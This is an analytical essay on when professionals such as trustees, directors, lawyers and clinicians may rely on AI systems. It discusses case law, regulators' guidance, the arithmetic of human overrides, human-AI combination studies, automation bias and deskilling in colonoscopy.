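Under Section 9, the beneficiaries give up their claim against a trustee who delegated carefully, but the trust gains an agent who owes it a duty of care. By accepting the job, the agent submits to the courts of the trust's home state. If the trustee gives the portfolio to a computer program instead, the program owes the trust no duty and has no money to pay damages. Releasing the trustee from liability could then leave the beneficiaries with no claim against anyone.

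The closest equivalent to a legal agent is the company that supplies the program. The Oregon State Bar took this approach in a February 2026 ethics opinion on AI agents that talk to a law firm's prospective clients. American lawyers must supervise the non-lawyers who assist them, and according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the Oregon bar applied this rule to the lawyer's dealings with the service provider rather than treating the AI agent as an assistant. The lawyer must also understand how the AI agent responds to particular prompts, and monitor it so that it does not promise results or appear to take someone on as a client.

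Whether a vendor can fill the agent's role depends on the contract. If a vendor promised to meet a maximum error rate, report faults, keep records of each output and pay for harm caused by its own carelessness, it would owe much of what a human agent owes. But some contracts shift the risk to the professional. Medical Protection, an organisation that advises and defends doctors, tells them to be cautious about agreeing to indemnify anyone against a claim in a contract with an AI supplier. The official commentary on section 9 similarly warns that a trustee hiring a human agent cannot prudently accept a term that leaves the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. By that standard, a trustee who accepts a software licence excluding all liability has been careless in setting the terms, however good the software is.

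Even a generous vendor may be unable to explain why its software cleared one woman's scan, a difficulty Millar and Kerr raised about expert robots. Stronger performance evidence can partly make up for this. Professionals question an agent partly to find out whether the agent's judgment is reliable, and they can often measure that more directly with software. Ten years of a fund manager's returns give a trustee only ten annual figures, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck. A clinic can test scan-reading software on 50,000 past scans and count its misses, and the software will treat the next scan the same way as long as the version doesn't change. Good evidence helps the clinic show that it chose carefully, but if the software misses a woman's cancer and she has a valid claim, the vendor, an insurer or the clinic still has to pay her. A professional who wants the protection that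 section 9 gives trustees should therefore have both good evidence and a vendor or insurer that will pay.

### When the task can be delegated but the duty cannot

Section 9 releases a trustee who delegates carefully, but a defendant who owes what English lawyers call a non-delegable duty can be liable for a contractor's carelessness even after choosing the contractor with care. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013).

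In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. Both worked for an independent contractor hired by the education authority, and a hirer is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence. The lower courts struck out her claim that the authority owed her a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court restored it and sent the case back to the High Court to establish the facts.

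Lord Sumption explained that the holder of a non-delegable duty can usually delegate the work. But the holder must ensure that whoever does the work does it carefully, and is liable if they do not. He treated these duties as exceptional, because negligence law normally makes people liable only for their own fault. Leaving aside cases about hazards, he identified five features that they share:

- The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant.
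- An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
- The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work personally or uses someone else.
- The defendant has delegated a function that is part of that positive duty, along with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
- The contractor has been negligent in performing that function, not in some side matter.

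This rule has strict limits. A school is not liable under it for a careless bus driver or zoo, because the school has not delegated control over the child to them. In an earlier case that Lord Sumption approved, a hospital was not liable for an independent laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient the sample came from.

The breast-screening clinic probably owes its patients a non-delegable duty, because it undertook to screen them and they had no say in how it read their scans. If it had sent the scans to an outside company whose radiologist carelessly missed a tumour, the clinic would probably be liable, even if it had chosen the company well.

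Software makes the fifth feature difficult to apply, because only people and organisations can be negligent in law. If the vendor's engineers had been careless, a court might hold the clinic responsible, but it would first have to decide that the clinic had delegated the reading of scans to the vendor and had not merely bought equipment from it. If everyone had been careful and the missed cancer was an error to be expected even from a good system, *Woodland* would not obviously make the clinic liable. A court could instead treat the system's reading as careless if a competent radiologist would have found the tumour. *Woodland* involved human contractors and does not settle which approach is right.

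### Whether a company director can rely on a system as an expert

Company directors decide on matters that few of them fully understand, such as the value of a business the company wants to buy. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely on experts. Under section 141(e) of its corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers good-faith reliance on "any other person" if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

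A forecasting system might meet two of the conditions for outside experts, since a company can select it carefully and it can be highly competent at its task, but it is not a person. An analysis published by Mondaq concludes that reliance on AI can be reasonable only through the people who use and validate it. JD Supra notes that California's equivalent statute also covers only listed kinds of people.

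The wording of Delaware's corporate statute supports the reading that directors are not protected when they rely directly on an automated system, because it is not a person, but they can still rely on people who use one. A finance director who tests a system's forecast and presents it to the board is an officer of the company, so the other directors can rely on the report. A vendor that gives the board its own expert report might also qualify, because Delaware statutes usually count companies as persons. A director could try to describe the system's output as one of the company's records, but a new prediction is much more like an opinion than a record. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so the system cannot sit on the board.

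Section 141(e) only gives directors a defence, so relying directly on a system without that defence is not automatically a breach of duty. A court would ask whether the directors had informed themselves adequately, and in Delaware a breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence. Goodwin (2026), a law firm's note to boards, argues that directors who use AI to inform themselves must be reasonably informed about the AI. It also argues that AI can serve a director's duties of care and oversight "but discharge neither".

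Delaware courts defer to directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that this deference assumes board decisions come from human judgment, which is no longer self-evident when algorithms shape those decisions. The objection is strong if a board adopts a system's price for a takeover without forming any view of its own. It is weaker if the board compared the system's past valuations with actual sale prices, restricted it to the kinds of company it had valued well, and decided to use it, because that board exercised business judgment about the method, though not about the price.

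The law on oversight is closer to the approach in section 9. Delaware's 1996 *Caremark* decision requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that when this monitoring uses AI, directors need not understand how the model works internally, but must make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise the system. It also warns that section 141(e) does not protect blind reliance.

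### Lawyers who did not check

The clearest examples of blind reliance come from litigation. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice dealt with two cases in which lawyers had submitted false citations to a court.

The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, was a claim for £89.4 million. The claimant and his solicitor filed witness statements to support an application. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with publicly available AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, but called his conduct a "lamentable failure"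 and referred him to his regulator.

In *Ayinde* itself, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI to prepare the document, though she later said she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. The case shows what happens when nobody checks citations, but the court did not establish that AI had produced the fake ones.

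The law centre that instructed the barrister did not normally check the authorities barristers cited. When the council's solicitor wrote that the cases did not exist, the centre's solicitor asked the barrister for copies, never received them, and approved a reply she had drafted. The court referred him to his regulator too. Under section 9, he might have been able to justify trusting a specialist at first, but he responded inadequately to a clear warning.

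The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It based this duty partly on its finding that freely available tools such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research, and tools have improved since June 2025. Lawyers would still need to check a much better tool's results, because anyone can look up a judgment in a few minutes and a false citation can mislead a judge. Checking is a greater burden for the clinic, because the only immediate way to confirm that a scan reported as clear is clear is for a radiologist to read it, which removes most of the saving from delegation.

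### What professional bodies require

Formal Opinion 512, published by the American Bar Association in July 2024, explains how the association's existing rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and may not rely on it alone for tasks that call for professional judgment. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, and testing a tool can sometimes replace checking all of its work. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read every contract if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of the documents and found them accurate.

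Later guidance has mostly applied existing duties to AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* states that AI creates no new ethical duties. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) reports that on 8 January 2026 Colorado became the first American jurisdiction to put AI into its ethics rules. Under a new comment in those rules, relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment for a client.

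California's guidance is stricter. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a lawyer's professional judgment "cannot be delegated to AI". It covers agentic AI, which can plan and carry out tasks without a person prompting each step. Such systems must not give legal advice or make substantive legal determinations without a lawyer's meaningful supervision and review, and must never file court documents by themselves. Lawyers must review and approve all outputs, supervise more autonomous systems more closely, and reassess systems periodically because updates can change them.

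California's requirements seem to leave less room for sampling than the American Bar Association does. But a California lawyer could review every contract summary without rereading every contract, so the two may be compatible in practice. It is harder to decide which tasks involve professional judgment. Advising a client to settle clearly does. Sorting a million emails by relevance may also require judgment, though lawyers have used software for it for years.

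California may also change its binding rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would amend six rules, and a second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026. One proposed comment would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of using AI, including what they put into it. *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, an article in the Daily Journal, objects that the draft never mentions agentic AI, although the state's Supreme Court had asked the committee to address it. The guidance does address it, but lawyers cannot be disciplined for breaching guidance as they can for breaching a rule.

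In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. It expects developers, employers or doctors who created, tested or updated a system to remain responsible for that work. A hospital doctor who had no part in buying a system is therefore not responsible for how the hospital tested it. The British pharmacy regulator likewise holds pharmacists "personally accountable" for their practice when they use AI, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement* (2026).

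The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) adds that doctors should confirm, as far as is reasonably practicable, that an AI output is accurate and suits the individual patient. The clinic in the example would have a weak argument that checking thousands of clear scans is impracticable, because its radiologists used to read every one.

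Regulators of investment advice have accepted much fuller delegation. A robo-adviser is a firm whose software recommends or manages a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire, often without a human adviser. In 2017, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that registered robo-advisers owe clients the same fiduciary duties as other advisers. They told these firms to consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information for suitable advice, and to test and monitor their software. The firm owes the duty even when no person has considered the client's portfolio.

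Professional bodies agree that the professional or firm remains responsible, but they differ on what that responsibility requires. Investment regulators hold a firm responsible for its robo-adviser's advice even though no person gave it, which is compatible with the argument for delegating to the more accurate procedure. California's position conflicts with that argument because lawyers there must also exercise personal judgment, so even a perfectly accurate system would not be enough.

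### Decisions the law reserves to people

Some laws restrict delegation no matter how accurate the system is. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An organisation can use health data for such a decision only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law.

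Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a person takes part in the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A European clinic that let software clear scans would have to consider whether an all-clear significantly affects the patient, which it probably does if she has cancer. If so, the clinic would need her explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tight limits on automated decisions that use health data.

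Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A tool that helps with the review may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The ban does not mention approvals, so insurers have more freedom to automate those. This makes sense if a wrongful denial harms a patient more than an unnecessary approval harms the insurer.

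A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges the kind of conduct that worried legislators. In November 2023, the families of two deceased members of the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans, which provide government-funded cover mainly for older people, sued it over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and cut off payment for nursing care. They also allege that very few patients appealed, but that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says that its physicians, not the program, make coverage decisions.

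Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is not the program's overall error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends mainly on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

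Illinois went further than California in August 2025, when it restricted AI in psychotherapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. The statute has no exception for a system that outperforms therapists. Illinois may be right to be cautious while there is little evidence about AI therapy, but a flat ban could also keep an effective treatment from people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

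### Where the law allows full delegation

Utah has taken the opposite approach to a narrower task. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances and injections. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the pharmacy receives them. After that, the system can issue renewals in that class without a doctor's approval, but it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the system.

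Utah's conditions resemble the requirements of section 9. The state limited the task to medicines that a doctor had already prescribed, required a trial period for each class of medicine, and ensured that doctors were available for doubtful cases. The insurance also partly addresses the problem that software cannot pay damages. The evidence for choosing this system is weaker. Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but agreement with doctors does not show that patients did well. Treating a new complaint is also a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a familiar drug.

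In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed doctors to fully delegate a diagnostic task when it authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. A family doctor's staff take the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No specialist has to interpret the images first. The FDA had reviewed a trial of the system used this way in family doctors' offices. The breast-screening clinic, by contrast, had tested its software only on past scans, and a woman whose cancer it missed might not have another mammogram for two or three years.

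## What a human check adds when the professional and the system disagree

A human check can change the result only when the professional disagrees with the system. If a radiologist reviews a flagged scan and agrees with the flag, the clinic calls the patient back, as it would have anyway. Checking therefore helps patients only if the professional is right often enough when the two disagree. Professionals who want the last word usually cite a case where a formula would have made an absurd mistake, and the best-known example comes from Meehl himself.

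### The broken-leg case

A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. It gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday, based on facts such as his age and occupation. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation leaves out broken bones because so few people have one on any given Friday. Anyone who knew about the cast would overrule the prediction.

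Grove and Meehl take the example seriously. Each such fact is rare, but there are many kinds, and together they might affect a sizeable share of cases. Even so, noticing such a fact does not exempt a clinician from being scored. Recht quotes Meehl's 1954 reply that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". If a doctor says that a patient is different from those in the table, the hospital should count how often the doctor has been right when saying so before.

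Grove and Meehl expect most overrides to fail this test. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and in the research they rarely do. But in nearly half of the studies Grove collected, the two were about equally accurate. On a yes-or-no question, that means the clinicians were right in about half of the disagreements, so they were not usually wrong.

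The studies also counted every disagreement, whether or not the clinician had noticed anything special. Grove and Meehl accept that most disagreements may arise because clinicians weigh the same facts inconsistently, and that these could hide a smaller number of sound overrides. If so, forbidding all overrides would make the clinicians even less accurate. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overruling a formula rather than a ban. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

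The broken leg is an unusually easy case because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. A parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems remorseful cannot be sure that he is, and does not know how much remorse reduces the risk. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons's remark that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss", and the board's members will likewise find it easier to remember the overrides that worked.

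### When an override improves accuracy

In the earlier example, a professional and a system each judged whether 1,000 patients were ill or healthy. The system was right for 88% of them and the professional for 80%. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the professional is equally likely to be wrong about a patient whether the system is right or wrong.

| | Professional right | Professional wrong |
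|---|---|---|
| System right | 704 | 176 |
| System wrong | 96 | 24 |

The professional and the system disagree about 272 patients (27.2%), and the system is right about 176 of those, or 65%. If the professional always overrides the system when they disagree, 176 correct answers become wrong and 96 wrong answers become correct, so accuracy falls from 88% to 80%, the same as without the system. Their agreement is reassuring, however, since they are right about 704 of the 728 patients on whom they agree, or 97%.

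Now suppose the professional usually defers to the system, overrules it for only 30 patients, and is right about 18 of them (60%). The overrides correct 18 errors and introduce 12, so accuracy rises to 88.6%. The professional is still less accurate than the system overall, but can tell which disagreements justify overruling it.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the professional makes n overrides and a share h of them are right, each right one corrects an error and each wrong one spoils a correct answer. The number of correct answers therefore changes by

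nh − n(1 − h) = n(2h − 1)

This is positive only if h is greater than one half. The system's own accuracy does not appear in the formula, but a better system makes the threshold harder to reach because it leaves fewer errors to find. When a question has many possible answers, such as what disease a patient has, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so the test becomes whether overrides correct more answers than they spoil.

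The threshold changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging a patient is worthwhile whenever the chance of illness is above one in eleven. Overruling an all-clear is therefore worthwhile if the doctor is right more than one time in eleven (9%), while dismissing a flag is worthwhile only if the doctor is right more than ten times in eleven (91%).

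Whether a clinic should check its flagged or cleared scans first depends on how rare the disease is as well as on these thresholds. In the screening example that Berz uses, a test flags 90 women with cancer and 891 without. A radiologist who dismissed flags at random would be right about 91% of the time, almost exactly the threshold, so even a little skill makes the flags worth reviewing. The test also clears 9,019 women, of whom 10 have cancer. A radiologist who recalled cleared women at random would be right about once in 900 times, and would have to do about 80 times better to reach the threshold of one in eleven.

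This is a reason for the breast-screening clinic to have its radiologists look at flagged scans, as it did. But a tumour that any competent radiologist would see is much like a broken leg, and a radiologist who recalled only women with such tumours would easily be right more than one time in eleven. The cancer in the clinic's case was visible, but no one at the clinic was in a position to notice it.

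A hospital needs many overrides to judge whether they are good enough. A doctor who was only guessing would be right in at least 18 of 30 overrides about 18% of the time, but in at least 60 of 100 less than 3% of the time. At 30 overrides per 1,000 patients, collecting 100 takes more than 3,000 patients. Most doctors will never build such a record alone, so a hospital would have to pool overrides that different doctors made for the same reason, such as a scar that the software tends to misread. A record that good would give doctors grounds for the next such override before they knew how it turned out, and its success would no longer be the moral luck that Millar and Kerr describe.

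### How often people are right to overrule a system

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, and endoscopists looked for growths in the bowel. Members of the public tried to spot fake videos or to predict from short profiles whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI systems that advised them were right in 77% of cases.

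In about 340 of every 1,000 cases, the AI's advice contradicted the person's own judgment. The AI was right in about 210 of these disagreements and wrong in about 130. People adopted the correct advice only 34% of the time, but rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time. They kept their own view in about 243 cases and were right in about 104 of them, or 43%.

When people held out against the AI's advice, they were right 43% of the time. If they had always given way, they would have given about 35 more correct answers per 1,000 on average. They did have some ability to choose when to hold out, since they were right in only 38% of all disagreements. These are averages over very different tasks, and in some of the ten datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

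*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review, found a similar pattern in more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse.

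In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger review, covering 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone.

Either number can mislead someone who sees it alone. A hospital that compares its doctors before and after they get an AI assistant will probably see an improvement and may credit the doctors' supervision of the AI. The second comparison suggests that the AI might have done even better alone. But that comparison rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The results also varied enormously between studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the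 automated process. A clinic can't predict its own results from these averages, but it has good reason to test its system alone before assuming that a doctor's review improves the results.

### Arrangements that beat both partners

Some combinations of a person and an AI system do better than either alone. Berger and colleagues tested a method they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

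Under this arrangement, professionals overrule the system only when two of them independently disagree with it. If each is right 80% of the time, this would happen for about 112 of the 1,000 patients in the example, and the professionals would be right about 77 of them, or 69%. Overall accuracy would rise from 88% to about 92%. A single professional who disagrees with the system is right only 35% of the time, so an override is justified only if a second professional also disagrees.

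The gain disappears if the system is accurate enough. If the two professionals are each right 80% of the time, their joint overrides are right more than half the time only if the system is right less than about 94% of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, two such doctors who agreed that it was wrong would be wrong more often than right.

In all ten datasets, the confirmation tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain would be larger if people and AI systems did not tend to find the same cases hard. When the first person had rightly disagreed with the AI, the tiebreaker agreed with that person only 47% of the time. The tree was still more accurate because tiebreakers supported the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, about twice as often as people changed their own minds.

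The tree can also do worse than the AI alone. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the paper's formula for independent errors, a confirmation tree with those people would be right only about 70% of the time. It also costs more, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. A hospital could limit the expense by using trainees for first opinions and its best specialists to break ties. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, the weakest third of people gained most from being paired with one of the strongest.

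Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found a similar benefit on open-ended questions. They gave five language models 2,133 written cases that physicians had diagnosed on an online platform. A program then merged the lists of possible diagnoses, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had been accurate on other cases. Groups that included both physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, or groups of only physicians or only models.

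They did better because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, so a less accurate partner can still help. But the models dated from 2023 and 2024, and each missed the diagnosis in at least a third of the cases. A system like MAI-DxO would leave physicians fewer misses to correct, and the study cannot show whether they would still catch the same share.

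In both studies, the physicians gave their opinions without seeing the AI's answer, and a fixed procedure combined the two. Dana and Thomas recommended a similar approach for clinicians and formulas in 2006. Dividing the work also seems to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 review that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the studies with this feature may have differed in other ways. The MASAI trial of breast screening divided the work this way, using AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists.

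Trials in which doctors consult a language model have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI's assessment came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources.

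The trial by Everett and colleagues complicates the case for having professionals form a judgment before seeing the AI's, since clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did no worse than those who gave their own first. The AI's written comparison may have protected the clinicians who saw its opinion first by making each disagreement explicit. Independence probably matters most when a professional would otherwise approve an answer at a glance.

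Two other trials found benefits from human involvement. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model were more accurate than students or the model alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of responses from the AI system AMIE contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts). Cardiologists usually noticed them, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. Invented findings are well suited to human checking because a doctor can compare them with the patient's record.

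### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, can make a human check worthless. The clearest measurement of it comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

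Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong for about 30% of the mammograms, which would make the system a poor product, so the study does not show how many errors radiologists would let through in practice. It does show that they may judge scans less independently than they think.

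Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial by researchers in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the good advice they missed in those three cases rather than harm from the errors.

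A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests how to reduce the damage. In it, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other language models had rated each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the margin of error was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The result fits the evidence on independent opinions, since the physicians could see when other systems doubted the advice. But a program could act on the traffic light too, which raises the question of whether the physician is needed.

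### Rejecting good advice

Professionals can also lower accuracy by trusting a system too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially after seeing one make a mistake. The reaction is understandable but usually unwise if the system's record is good. A system that is right 88% of the time has a 92% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases, so a doctor who gives up on it after one mistake will very likely do so within those 20 cases. A mistake gives the doctor new information only if the system's record had suggested that mistakes were less likely, or if it reveals a kind of case that the system regularly gets wrong.

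When correct advice contradicted the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, they ignored it about two-thirds of the time. That is strong evidence of reluctance, but it does not show that they distrusted algorithms in particular, because they had usually made up their minds first, and people are slow to change their minds whoever is advising them. In endoscopy, doctors' irritation with the software may be more mundane. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) mention in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some doctors found the alert sound disturbing and the false alarms exhausting.

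In the one dataset where dermatologists received explanations with the AI's advice, they were no more accurate than with the advice alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review, improvements over unaided people were larger in studies where the AI's advice came with an explanation, but this again is a correlation. A hospital should not assume that explanations make its doctors better at judging when to overrule the system.

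Doctors can trust an AI system too little or too much, so telling them to be more sceptical, or less, will reduce one kind of error and increase the other. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who consulted an AI system corrected some of their own mistakes but also abandoned some correct diagnoses for the system's wrong ones. They improved most on the rarest diseases, which they had been worst at diagnosing alone. A doctor who knew this could defer to the system more on rare diseases and less on familiar ones, which would do more good than becoming more or less sceptical in general.

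### Loss of skill

A professional who relies on a system for long enough may become less able to check it. Recht lists this loss of expertise among the drawbacks of automated rules. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). It looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen, and used it in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

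The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

This was not a randomised comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier (Science Media Centre, 2025). Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

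A Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first stage and 27.2% in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last stages.

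Both findings could be correct. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Doctors might look less carefully while they are used to having help, then become careful again once it is gone. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small decline, and three of its six experienced doctors did get worse. There is even some evidence that AI helps beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

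Someone who cares only about results can reply that a skill is worth keeping only if it still improves results. Grove and Meehl state the principle in their discussion of overrides: "if something pays off—a question of fact—then we should use it". If patients do better with a machine that has made a skill unnecessary, preserving that skill does nothing for them.

One might apply this to the colonoscopy figures. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If a hospital gained those eight percentage points when it used AI and lost six, as in Poland, when it did not, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials may exaggerate the gain, if some doctors in the comparison groups had already got used to AI and become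 worse without it. AI also does not help everywhere. A trial at Zhou's own hospital found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without, and a hospital with that result would be risking its doctors' skills without finding more adenomas.

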